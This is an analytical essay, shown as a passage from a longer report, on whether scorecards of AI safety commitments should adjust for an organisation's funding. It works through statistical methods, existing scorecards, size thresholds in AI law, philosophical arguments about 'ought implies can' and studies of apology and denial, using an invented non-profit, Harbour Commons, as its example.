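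When only one organisation's funding changes, the analyst can use the synthetic control method, which compares that organisation with a weighted average of several others. The analyst chooses the weights so that the average matches the organisation's own record before the change. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* used this method to study child mortality and vaccination, and the researchers believed theirs was the first such analysis of any human rights treaty. For Harbour Commons, the comparison might be 60% of one group's record and 40% of another's. The match would need to hold for several years before the funding changed, and many AI non-profits haven't existed that long.

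A 15-point gain would suggest that a lack of money had held the funded groups back on average, though some of them might already have had enough. If there were no gain, the groups might have been unwilling, or they might have lacked something the grants could not buy within two years, such as access to a company's unreleased model.

### When capacity is partly chosen

The most serious problem with controlling for capacity is that organisations partly create their own. A director who cares about a promise looks for money and hires people to carry it out, which increases the organisation's capacity to keep it. She also spends more of the organisation's existing money on the promise. An analyst who compares only organisations with equal capacity can still see the effect of caring on how existing money is spent, but not its effect through fundraising and hiring.

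Suppose C and D start with $1.5 million each and know the same donors. C's director spends the spring raising another $3 million for safety work, while D's director doesn't try. C then keeps 12 of its 20 commitments and D keeps 6. If the best organisation with $4.5 million keeps 16 and the best with $1.5 million keeps 8, C and D both score 75%, so the adjustment hides the result of C's effort.

In SERF, Randolph and colleagues measure a government's capacity by the size of the country's whole economy rather than by what the state collects or spends, since a government may have a small budget because it chose low taxes. A non-profit has no economy of its own. The closest equivalent is the amount it could have raised if it had tried, which an outsider can only guess from grants it turned down or never applied for.

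Leaving capacity out of the comparison creates the opposite problem, because an organisation is then blamed for its donors' decisions. The Center for AI Policy asked many donors for money and couldn't raise enough, so it would be wrong to treat its small budget as a sign that it didn't care.

Controlling for capacity can also create misleading patterns. Suppose a group can reach $3 million either by working hard at fundraising or by having a rich founder. Among groups that have $3 million, those without a rich founder must have worked hard, so those with one will tend to have worked less hard, even if founder wealth and effort are unrelated across all non-profits. An analyst could easily mistake this pattern for evidence that having a rich founder reduces effort.

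An analyst can reduce these problems by measuring capacity just before an organisation makes a promise, because the organisation can't yet have raised money specifically to keep that promise. In the example, C and D would then both count as having $1.5 million. Compared with the same best peer, which kept 8 commitments, C would score 150% and D 75%. C's score would again reflect its effort, but also any luck it had in finding a generous donor. It is therefore useful to report scores using capacity both before the promise and at the deadline, and to explain why they differ.

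A change in funding that the organisation did nothing to cause would be better evidence. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, AI safety groups that were counting on grants from its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, lost funding for reasons unrelated to their own work. A researcher could compare the promises they kept afterwards with those kept by similar groups that had other donors. Bankman-Fried's grantees may have been newer or more ambitious, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would avoid much of the problem that organisations choose their own capacity.

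### Could these methods work for AI non-profits?

Nobody appears to have applied any of these methods to promises made by AI non-profits. One obstacle is the small number of organisations to compare. SERF can use data from about 200 countries over three decades, while an analyst might struggle to find 20 AI non-profits that have made similar promises with clear deadlines.

A frontier based on a few organisations is usually too low. Suppose each group with $1.5 million has a 10% chance of keeping at least 12 commitments. The chance that at least one group does so is 27% among three such groups and 88% among 20. A's adjusted score could therefore fall from 75% to 50% just because the analyst found more peers.

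Even the raw scores are uncertain. If A's 20 commitments are a sample of the many it might have made, keeping 6 is consistent with an underlying rate of about 15% to 52%. For B, the range is about 39% to 78%. Regression can also be misleading with small samples. With 12 organisations and 11 unrelated measures of capacity, the equation would normally fit the data perfectly, even if none of the measures affected whether organisations kept their commitments.

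The figures may also be poor. Berrett interviewed 36 leaders of local branches of Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity, and found that many of their efficiency measures didn't really measure efficiency. She wrote in the Journal of Public and Nonprofit Affairs that many non-profits don't regularly collect the data they would need, sometimes because they can't afford to. If the analyst leaves out groups with no records, the remaining small organisations will probably be better run than most, and a typical small group will look worse by comparison than it should.

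Even careful work can contain errors. The SERF technical note gives India's stunting rate as 34.7% in one place but uses 31.7% in its calculation. The higher figure would have reduced India's score from 61% to 57%. An error about the best performer does more damage because it can change the score of every country or organisation near it on the frontier. If one AI group exaggerates its record, honest groups with similar budgets may all appear to have fallen short.

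A frontier can also be too low because everyone does badly. If no organisation with $1.5 million has ever paid for an outside safety test, A can score 100% without paying for one. HRMI's comparison with the best result at any income partly solves this. A scores 33% when measured against B's best peer, which kept 18 commitments, but that score makes no allowance for A's small budget.

The price of promised work can also be compared with the money an organisation had available. Eight runs of PaperBench cost about $76,000. If A had promised those runs and had $150,000 in unrestricted funds that it didn't need for rent, salaries or other promises, it could have afforded them, even if no group of its size had ever paid for that many.

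## Do published scorecards of AI safety commitments adjust for capacity?

Four well-known scorecards grade AI developers on safety or openness, and none adjusts for capacity. They grade companies almost exclusively, though reviews of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring agreements, which involve its non-profit parent, are an exception. But the companies range from start-ups to some of the richest firms in the world, so their scores give some idea of how much size matters.

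### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple signed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked how well all 16 had kept them. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find flaws, and whether it reports its models' limitations. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and settled the others by discussion with their co-authors. The study counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

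The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The 17% average depends on Palantir's score. The paper's summary includes Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero, but its detailed tables show Palantir with all three points for weight security, which raises the average to 22.9%. With so few companies, one disputed score can change an average by more than a third, even before any adjustment for capacity.

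#### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on an indicator if they found too little public evidence that it had kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required a company to publish anything, so a company could fulfil the other seven privately and get no credit. Adobe, for example, tested its image generator internally but scored zero because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. Amazon described several ways it attacked its own models but not the results, so it got no point for reporting results. Companies also have a good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights, since the details could help someone steal them.

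Some commitments didn't suit some of the companies that signed them. Wang and colleagues pointed out that securing model weights made little sense for signers that mostly don't develop models. They recommended tailoring future commitments to each company or to its role in the industry.

They handle this problem inconsistently in their own scoring. Companies that make no images or sound got all four points for watermarking by default. Those points are 13% of the 30 available, as much as Apple earned in total. Anthropic, which received them, scored 24 out of 30 (80%), but would have scored 20 out of 26 (77%) without the indicators that didn't apply.

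A non-profit would score zero whether it had no money for a test, ran the test without publishing it, or signed a list of promises written for a different kind of organisation. Only the first of these is a lack of capacity.

#### The six highest scorers

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. They averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%.

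Capacity may partly explain this. The forum's members include several of the world's richest companies and two very well-funded start-ups, while the three start-ups outside the forum that build their own models, Cohere, Inflection and Stability AI, all scored below 45%. But having a lot of money was not enough for a high score. Apple is about as rich as any of the members and scored lowest of all, and Nvidia scored only 50%. Money may still have been necessary, since no signer without a lot of it got a high score.

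Forum membership itself may also help explain the gap. Two of the 30 indicators concern sharing information with other companies, and members earned those points largely by belonging to the forum. Without those two indicators, members would average 72.6% and the others 42.1%, narrowing the gap only from 34 percentage points to 30. The forum also publishes guidance on carrying out safety commitments, which may have helped its members.

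All six members signed in the first round, in July 2023, so they had longer to act than later signers. Wang and colleagues thought a more likely reason for their scores was that the commitments suited the way the members already worked. If so, the scores partly reflect how easy the promises were for them to keep, which Downs and colleagues also suspected of treaties.

Inflection, the only first-round signatory outside the forum, scored 37%. Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024. That may well have left Inflection short of the capacity to keep its promises, but it is only one company.

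Companies lost some points on things that cost very little. OpenAI got no credit for reporting its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses, though it could have written a page on each for far less than it spent on testing. Apple, IBM and Nvidia scored zero on offering rewards to outsiders who find flaws in their AI systems. They may have had reasons for this, or practices they didn't publish, but a lack of money is not a plausible explanation.

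Wang and colleagues did not use revenue, staff numbers or any other measure of company size in their scores or in their analysis of the results, so they made no allowance for differences in companies' resources. Resources appear mainly in one indicator, which credits a company for giving its trust and safety team enough resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection earned that point.

### Three other scorecards

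At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations promised to publish policies for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. The Midas Project (2025), a small watchdog non-profit, graded them in February 2025, when the policies were due. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers a much wider range of safety practices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies disclose about their models.

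| Scorecard | Who it grades | Any non-profits? | Allowance for resources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House study, Wang and colleagues | 16 companies | No | None |
| Seoul tracker, The Midas Project | 16 signatories | No, but one is a state-funded research institute | None announced |
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | 9 companies | No, but OpenAI has a non-profit parent | None |
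| Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues | 13 companies | No | None |

The research institute is the Technology Innovation Institute, which the Abu Dhabi government funds. It resembles a non-profit in some ways, but its state funding makes it a poor guide to what a small charity could do.

#### The Seoul tracker

Ten of the 16 signatories failed to publicly fulfil every part of the Seoul promise, and six received an F. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that four more companies later joined the commitments, and counts 12 companies with published policies.

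A policy costs much less to write than to carry out, so a tight budget was a weak excuse for a signatory that published nothing by the deadline. But a good grade for a policy is not evidence that the organisation can afford to follow it. A non-profit could copy most of Anthropic's policy in a week and have no money for the tests it describes. It would then be graded well for promising too much, and the gap between its policy and its practice would appear only when it released a model.

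#### The AI Safety Index

For the Summer 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic scored highest (2.66, where an A is worth 4) and Mistral lowest (0.33). The Future of Life Institute had the reviewers apply absolute standards so that expectations would be the same "regardless of company size or geography".

The institute gave reviewers background on Chinese regulation so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies by American and European disclosure habits. Similar background on company size would have been useful. Mistral is much smaller than Google, and the overall grades don't show whether that contributed to its last place.

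Greater resources can also raise a company's grade directly. One indicator covers support for outside safety researchers, including funding and mentorships, which a rich company can provide more easily. Another records whether a company completed the institute's 35-question survey, which only five of the nine did. Alibaba and xAI did not complete it, though they surely had enough staff to do so. A non-profit with five employees might lose credit because nobody had time.

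Some failures are so widespread that a lack of money can't be the main cause. None of the nine companies tested the flagship model that the index assessed in a human uplift trial, which is a controlled experiment that measures how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. These trials can be expensive, but Google and Meta could pay for one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Pausing might lose them a lot of business, but it doesn't require the money and staff that a new test does.

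Like Wang and colleagues, the institute relies mainly on public information. It acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety practices.

#### The Transparency Index

The Transparency Index gives the clearest evidence that small organisations can do well. It scores companies on 100 indicators, including training data, computing power, risks and how people use a model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. IBM came first in 2025 with 95, followed by two start-ups, Writer and AI21 Labs. These three averaged 78, while a middle group that included Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI averaged 36. But Midjourney, also a small company, tied with xAI for last place at 14.

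Wan and colleagues concluded that the scores mostly reflect how highly each company prioritises transparency. Companies that prepared their own reports and worked with the researchers to improve them scored considerably higher. Doing so takes staff time, but AI21 Labs found enough to raise its score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

The top three companies sell mainly to other businesses, whose purchasing departments often want to know how a product works. These companies may therefore have had a stronger commercial reason to disclose. Disclosure is also cheaper than most safety testing. A start-up that can describe its training data may still be unable to pay for a thorough hacking test, so these results don't justify dismissing every small group's claim that it couldn't afford one.

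Non-profits such as EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI might do well on the indicators for data and code, since they routinely publish both. Other indicators would suit them badly, such as the one for disclosing the five largest government contracts to use the model. It makes little sense for a group that gives its models away and may not know who uses them.

### How the law adjusts for size

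Lawmakers have usually dealt with differences in capacity by giving small developers fewer duties. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of several of these laws as background, but did not use them to set grades.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest rules apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. Smaller developers covered by the law must still publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

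New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. Developers above it will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version the legislature first passed, in 2025, instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train advanced models, and it exempted accredited universities doing academic research.

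Neither state's law exempts non-profits as such, but few non-profits could afford to train a model large enough to fall under either. If an H100 chip rents for $2.50 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $170 million, excluding failed runs, staff and data. Harbour Commons, with its budget of about $2.4 million, would need to save its entire income for 70 years.

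Revenue can be a poor measure of capacity for the few well-funded organisations. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a company could raise billions, sell nothing and stay below the $500 million threshold. A foundation with a large endowment could also stay below it, and it is unclear how the rule would treat a charity's grants or donated computing time. New York's earlier version avoided some of these problems by using a spending threshold, since an organisation that has spent $100 million on training will find it hard to argue that it can't afford a safety test.

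A threshold also creates a sudden jump in duties. A developer with revenue of $499 million escapes rules that apply to one with $501 million, though both can afford nearly the same tests. But both can find out in advance what the law requires of them, which they couldn't do with an adjusted score that depends on how other organisations perform.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act mostly bases duties on the model rather than the developer's revenue. Its rules for general-purpose models cover any person or organisation that puts one on the market, paid or free, so they include non-profits. European Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images or video. At the rental price above, that much computing would cost about $170,000, which a small non-profit could afford.

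Developers of these models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts free and open-source models from most of the documentation, which helps many non-profits, but their developers still need the copyright policy and the summary. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, which would cost about $17 million. The developer must also test such a model for dangerous behaviour, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, even if the model is open-source and the developer is a charity.

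The Act makes some allowance for small developers by calling for simpler ways for small and medium-sized enterprises to comply. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to following the Act, lets smaller companies ask the Commission's AI Office for help arranging outside evaluations. Under the EU's usual definition, such an enterprise has fewer than 250 staff and no more than €50 million in turnover or €43 million in assets. The definition covers any body engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal form, so a non-profit that sells services can qualify, but one that relies on grants and charges for nothing might not.

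The fines are adjusted less for an organisation's size. For developers of general-purpose models, the maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a non-profit with a turnover of €2.5 million, 3% would be €75,000, so the maximum would be €15 million, or six years' income. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate and would be unlikely to impose that much. For most other breaches of the Act, small enterprises face the lower of the two limits.

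### Should a scorecard report both a raw and an adjusted score?

The White House study's results illustrate what a second score, adjusted for capacity, could add. Meta met 20 of the 30 indicators and Stability AI met 11. Among the other technology giants, Google scored highest, with 23. Between Cohere and Inflection, Cohere scored higher, with 13. If these groups are treated as the peers of Meta and Stability AI respectively, a simple form of frontier scoring, which divides each company's score by its best peer's, puts the two almost level, at 87% and 85%.

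| Score | Meta | Stability AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | 67% | 37% |
| Compared with its best peer | 87% | 85% |
| If Anthropic also counts as a peer of Stability AI | 87% | 46% |

The raw score better reflects what the public received. Wang and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Stability AI's flagship model, and even if a small budget was the reason, its users were no better informed. The adjusted score is more useful for deciding what to do about the gap. A funder who saw only the raw 37% might conclude that Stability AI didn't care, while one who saw only the adjusted 85% might think it had done nearly as much as Meta. Seeing both would at least prompt the funder to ask what the company could have afforded.

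But the adjusted score depends on the choice of peers, as it did for the invented organisations A and B. Anthropic was a young company like Stability AI but had far more money, and including it among the peers cuts Stability AI's adjusted score nearly in half.

Organisations would probably also quote whichever score was higher. A small group with a raw score of 37% could advertise its adjusted score of 85% to donors who did not know what it meant. Adjusting the scores would also take a lot of extra work. The 2025 Transparency Index took its team a year without adjustment.

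Adjusting for capacity also can't fix a raw score that combines different kinds of failure. Suppose a small group ran three safety tests and published none of the results. The adjustment would raise its score because the group had little money, even though its problem was that it hadn't published.

Scorecards could start by recording separately whether an organisation didn't do something, did it without publishing enough evidence, or had no reason to do it. Outsiders often won't know which applies, so scorecards should also allow "unknown" as an answer. The scorer could then print the raw score next to the organisation's income, unrestricted funds and number of staff, and add an adjusted score only if there are enough similar organisations for comparison. An entry for Harbour Commons might show that it kept four of its five commitments, didn't carry out the hacking test, and had a budget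 of $2.4 million, $300,000 in unrestricted funds and eleven staff.

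## When is a lack of resources no excuse?

Philosophers use the phrase "ought implies can" for the principle that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. If the principle applies to organisations, a non-profit that really couldn't pay for a promised safety test was not at fault for leaving it undone.

*Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (Bradley 2024) reviews the main arguments for the principle that "ought" implies "can". One is that people can't sensibly deliberate about the impossible. If a gale is driving a sailor towards France, he has no reason to ask himself whether to land there. Another is that inability is normally an excuse. If sharks would stop Aurelia from reaching a drowning man, nobody would say she had a duty to save him. But even philosophers who accept the principle think it excuses less than it seems to.

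### Becoming unable

*I Ought, Therefore I Can* (Vranas, 2007) argues that a person has a duty at a given moment only if they have both the ability and the opportunity to fulfil it at that moment. Vranas imagines a student who goes to the cinema the night before a paper is due. At 8:57 the next morning, she tells her professor that she can't hand it in by 9:00, so she no longer has a duty to.

This looks like an easy way to escape any duty. *The Culpable Inability Problem for Synchronic and Diachronic 'Ought Implies Can'* (King, 2019) discusses this problem. Vranas accepts that the student's duty has expired by 8:57, but says she is still to blame and deserves to fail the course because she did wrong the night before, when she could still have written the paper. Bradley reaches much the same verdict for a different reason. He thinks that when people are talking about blame, inability excuses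 only those who are not to blame for being unable.

Most people seem to agree that inability is no excuse when it is the person's own fault. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) describe an experiment in which Adams promises to meet his friend Brown for lunch at noon. In one version Adams chooses not to leave in time, and in the other his car breaks down. According to *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, most participants said that a man in this position ought to keep his promise even though he couldn't, but only when he was to blame for being unable to.

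Vranas (2018), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey*, gives the example of Paul, a wealthy man who promised his young daughter an apartment in Manhattan if she ever got a doctorate. Twenty years later she has the doctorate, partly because of the promise, but Paul has gambled away his fortune. Vranas thinks Paul no longer has a duty to buy the apartment. But when a duty expires, it usually leaves other duties, such as to repay a debt late, to apologise or to explain.

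An analyst should check why an organisation ran short of money, as well as whether its unrestricted funds covered the cost of its promise. Suppose Harbour Commons had $300,000 in January but only $90,000 in October, too little for the $180,000 test it had promised. If a donor withdrew the other $210,000, the excuse is a good one. If the director spent it in August on a longer training run, Harbour Commons still couldn't pay in October, but because of its own choice. If she spent it on repairing the damage from a break-in, she also caused the shortage, though probably with good reason.

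### Unable or unwilling?

A director might say that she couldn't bring herself to delay a release while rivals were publishing theirs. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, argues that being unable to bring yourself to do something does not remove the duty to do it. He counts a person as able to do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. His example is Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the roadside because he is too selfish to take it to the kerb. Bill wishes he had more willpower, but he would succeed if he tried, so he is able to take the rubbish to the kerb and still has a duty to do so.

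Estlund adds that it makes no difference how many people are like Bill. If Nina, Kim and then everyone else in the world offered the same excuse, it would still fail for each of them. Similarly, if every small AI group could afford outside testing but didn't want to pay for it, none of them would be excused.

Estlund mainly argues against the idea that human nature limits what justice can demand. Southwood argues that this objection fails, though instructively. A director who prefers a training run to a test is a much easier case, because nobody thinks human nature requires that preference.

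Under this definition, an analyst measuring a group's capacity should also count money it would probably have raised by asking, since trying can include asking donors. A group with $90,000 that would probably have raised another $90,000 this way was able to pay for a $180,000 test. But a mere possibility of success isn't enough. Estlund points out that anyone might draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack, but nobody has the ability to do it on demand. Similarly, a group that could have paid only if a stranger had happened to send a large cheque was unable to pay.

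Someone inside an organisation can have an excuse that the organisation lacks. If the director of Harbour Commons refuses to pay for the test, the engineer who was supposed to prepare the model may be unable to do anything about it, but the organisation as a whole is unwilling.

### Careless promises and late warnings

An organisation can also be at fault for having made the promise. *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty* sets four conditions for a permissible promise: it must be for a morally permissible end, must not deceive, must be in good faith, and must rest on a realistic assessment of oneself. A promise can meet these conditions even if outside events might prevent the promiser from keeping it. Promisers' doubts about their own resolve are a more serious problem. By this standard, Harbour Commons could promise a test knowing that a donor might withdraw, as long as it didn't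 hide the risk, but it should not promise one if the director suspects she will spend the money on training instead.

*The Promising Puzzle* argues that it is wrong to promise something the evidence suggests you won't do. That doesn't rule out every difficult promise, because people sometimes have good evidence that they will succeed where others failed. A group that has paid for a test three years running has such evidence, which a new group with the same budget may lack.

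Estlund discusses a related case from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. Professor Procrastinate ought to agree to review a book and then write the review, but if he agrees, he will never write it. Many philosophers conclude that he ought to decline. Estlund takes no side, but argues that a duty to do two things together doesn't imply a duty to do one of them alone. Steak sauce is good with steak, but that is no reason to want the sauce without the steak. A non-profit that ought to promise a test and run it may therefore have no reason to make the promise if it won't run the test.

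A promise can also be dishonest from the start and become unaffordable later. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's Principle M, reproduced in *Scanlon's Principle M* (Lee, 2010), forbids people from getting others to act by offering to do something in return that they don't intend to do, when they can foresee that the others will suffer a significant loss and there is no special justification. A director who announces a test to win a grant, with no intention of running it, may breach this principle even if the money later runs out. The accounts would show a capacity shortfall, but the shortage would not excuse her.

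A small budget also seldom excuses an organisation for not telling people that it will break a commitment, since the announcement takes an hour to write. Suppose a clinic plans to build its booking system on Harbour Commons's new model, and cancels its own $20,000 security review because Harbour Commons has promised to test the model. If Harbour Commons announces in June that it can't pay for the test, the clinic can reinstate its review. If Harbour Commons says nothing, the clinic may go ahead with a system that nobody has checked.

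If Harbour Commons could have paid for the test, its warning to the clinic in June would reduce the harm but would not release the organisation from its promise. Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (2023), a set of course notes, explains that some of Scanlon's principles let people correct a mistaken expectation by giving a warning, but his principle about promises requires them to do what they promised.

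### Blame and reliance

A lack of resources matters a great deal when judging whether Harbour Commons deserves blame, but very little when deciding whether the clinic should rely on it.

Bradley's account of "ought" helps to explain why people confuse falling short of an ideal with being at fault. He distinguishes using the word to express an ideal, to guide a decision and to assign blame. A professor might say that a student who has been in a coma ought to hand in her paper by 9:00, meaning only that the course requires it. Similarly, "Harbour Commons ought to have tested its model" can be true as a statement of the ideal even if nobody was at fault, and the director's excuse, however good, doesn't make the clinic's patients any safer.

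Of the two invented non-profits, A kept only 30% of its commitments and the much richer B kept 60%, but A scored higher when each was compared with the best group of its size. The adjusted scores might help a funder decide which group had tried harder. But a clinic that needs to know whether A will keep its next promise should start from the unadjusted 30%, and should normally prefer to depend on B.

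The reason for past failures can still help predict future ones. If A failed because it was poor and has just received enough money for its next test, its chance of running that test is probably well above 30%. If A failed because its director didn't care, the money may make little difference. In the first case, the clinic should raise its estimate because A's circumstances have changed, not because A had a good excuse.

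### Harm does not shrink with the budget

A more serious objection to making allowances for small organisations is that their releases can do as much harm as a rich company's. If Harbour Commons releases a model that helps criminals steal a hospital's records, the patients lose just as much privacy. A group that can't afford to release a model safely should therefore not release it.

This argument is consistent with "ought implies can", because even the poorest group can obey a duty to test models before release by not releasing any. Vranas's 2018 article covers duties of this form. For example, suppose someone must give a vaccination tomorrow if they make the vaccine today. A person who can't make the vaccine can't give the vaccination, but can still obey the duty, since it forbids only making the vaccine and then failing to give it.

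The value of a test to potential victims does not depend on the developer's budget. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an untested model will lead to an attack costing its victims $50 million, and that a $180,000 test would prevent half of such attacks. The expected loss is $1 million, so the test is worth $500,000 to the potential victims, well above its price. If the chance of an attack is only 0.1%, the test is worth $25,000 and may be a waste of money even for a rich company.

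The objection applies only to dangerous acts, though. If a watchdog stops updating its tracker because it can't pay for the work, the public loses a useful service, but the watchdog hasn't exposed anyone to a new danger, provided it says the tracker is out of date. An analyst can therefore set a fixed minimum for acts that could seriously harm others, and adjust for capacity only above that minimum. This resembles the UN committee's minimum core of duties, but a minimum for dangerous releases can be stricter, because an organisation can nearly always hold back a release, however few resources it has.

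Suppose the Harbour Commons model needs at least the shorter hacking test, which costs $95,000, but the organisation has promised the full test, which costs $180,000.

| Money available | What it can afford | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $90,000 | Neither test | It should not release the model yet |
| $110,000 | The shorter test | It may release if the model passes, and a lack of money excuses the rest |
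| $300,000 | Either test | Passing the shorter test meets the minimum, but a lack of money doesn't excuse the rest |

It makes sense to base the minimum amount of testing on what the model can probably do, so that a small model with weak coding skills needs less testing than one close to the best available. If the minimum were only "a test", a group could meet it by stopping each attempt too early to find anything, but almost nobody outside the largest companies could meet a requirement for the most thorough test available.

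#### Leaving the field to rich firms

High minimum safety requirements could leave only rich firms able to release capable models. Researchers outside those firms would then have fewer models to examine freely, and the public would depend more on companies that themselves skip safety tests they could afford, such as human uplift trials.

This is a good reason to worry about the cost of testing, but a weaker reason to let small groups skip the tests. The benefits of open research don't make a dangerous model less dangerous to the hospital. A funder who wants more small developers can pay for their tests. Harbour Commons, which has $90,000, would need another $90,000 for this. Several groups could also share one testing team.

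Small developers sometimes argue that their release adds little danger because similar models are already public. That may well be true, and it could justify a lower minimum. But a rich company releasing the same model could make the same argument, so it is not a reason to adjust the minimum for capacity.

### Why pleas of poverty attract the insincere

The claim "we ran out of money" is easy to make and hard to check. It also shifts the blame from an organisation's character to its circumstances. An organisation that chose to skip a test therefore has a strong reason to say it couldn't afford the test.

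Suppose ten groups miss a promised test. Six lacked the money and four preferred to spend it on something else, but all ten say they couldn't afford it. An analyst who believes them all is right 60% of the time, and the claim doesn't help to tell the two kinds of group apart. If the analyst accepts it only from groups that publish their accounts and the tester's price quote, and one of the four insincere groups produces misleading figures, the claim is true for six of the seven groups accepted, or 86%. But if two of the six honest groups have nobody to prepare the figures, the analyst will reject their excuse even though it is true.

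#### Experiments on apology and denial

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, compared how people treat failures of competence and failures of integrity. They showed 200 business students a video of a job interview and asked them to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The recruiter tells the candidate that, according to her references, she once filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In some versions the references blame her poor knowledge of the tax code, and in others they say she did it on purpose. The candidate then either takes responsibility and apologises, or denies it and blames office politics.

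In a second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling by the state accountancy board that found the candidate either guilty or innocent. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher is better for the candidate.

| Accusation and response | Integrity, no ruling | Would hire, no ruling | Integrity, found guilty | Would hire, found guilty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor knowledge, apologised | 5.32 | 4.56 | 4.60 | 4.21 |
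| Poor knowledge, denied | 4.27 | 4.22 | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| On purpose, apologised | 2.73 | 3.57 | 2.63 | 4.07 |
| On purpose, denied | 4.39 | 4.45 | 2.72 | 2.82 |

Without a ruling, apologising worked better after a failure of competence, and denial after a failure of integrity. The pattern was statistically significant on three of five measures in the first experiment and four of five in the second. Kim and colleagues explain that people treat one dishonest act as proof of bad character, but don't treat one poor performance as proof of incompetence. People still see someone who embezzled once as an embezzler, but a batter who has hit one home run can later strike out and still count as a home-run hitter.

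The tax return was equally wrong in every version, but a candidate who apologised for not knowing the rules scored 2.6 points higher on integrity than one who apologised for breaking them on purpose. Kim and colleagues warned that many real failures are ambiguous enough for people to describe them either way, and that this can reward lying. Candidates whom the board found guilty of deliberate misfiling scored no worse on integrity for having lied about it, but being caught lowered their hiring score by more than a point.

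The ratings also support the distinction between blame and reliance. Without a ruling, participants thought much better of the candidate who apologised for ignorance than of the one who apologised for deceit, and were more willing to hire her. But they would have given the two almost the same level of responsibility (3.04 and 3.08), and were about equally willing to take risks on them (3.30 and 3.33).

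These results apply only loosely to organisations that say they lacked resources. The participants were students judging one person they had never met, and "competence" meant knowledge, not money. A non-profit that says "we're sorry, but our donor withdrew" is apologising but also blaming something outside itself. Kim and colleagues tested only apologies that accepted full responsibility, and suggested that later studies look at apologies that place some of the blame elsewhere.

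Fuoli and colleagues later compared apology and denial by a company. Denial did more than apology to repair the company's reputation for integrity and benevolence, even when the evidence against the company was strong. The two did equally well at restoring people's willingness to trust it. If this also holds for non-profits, the risk of exposure may do little to deter them from making false excuses, at least in the short term, which strengthens the case for asking for figures.

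### What an organisation that cannot deliver should do

An honest organisation can do much of this work before it promises anything. Harbour Commons could have made its January announcement narrower and included a cost and a date: "By 1 October, an outside team will test whether our next model helps people break into computer systems. This will cost about $180,000, and we have raised $90,000. If we can't raise the rest by 1 June, we will say so and will not release the model untested." A donor could then see how much to give, and the clinic would know when to check whether it needs its own review.

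If the money doesn't arrive, Harbour Commons should report the gap on 1 June, or earlier if it knows sooner. The report should state how much is missing, which donors it has asked (or how many, if they want privacy), and what it can still afford. Harbour Commons should also contact anyone it knows is relying on the test, because the clinic may not read its website. If a donor gave money specifically for the test, Harbour Commons should offer to return it or ask to spend it on the shorter test.

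An organisation that lost its donor through no fault of its own doesn't necessarily need to apologise. Vranas thinks that someone who misses an appointment because of an accident owes an explanation, but not an apology that admits wrongdoing. In the second experiment by Kim and colleagues, candidates who apologised for deliberate misfiling and were then found innocent scored 3.39 on integrity, compared with 5.30 for those who had denied it. The organisation should simply explain that it lost its donor. One that spent the money on training should admit it, even though the experiments suggest that people will forgive it less readily.

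If Harbour Commons can't afford even the minimum test, it should publicly withdraw the promise and postpone the release. Withdrawing the promise alone would make its record look better without reducing the danger to others. If it has already released the model, it can stop distributing it and warn users, although it can't recall downloaded copies. Even a group with no money can take files down. LAION took its large image dataset offline in 2023 after researchers found links to child abuse images in it.

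## Did OpenAI leave its non-profit form because it lacked money?

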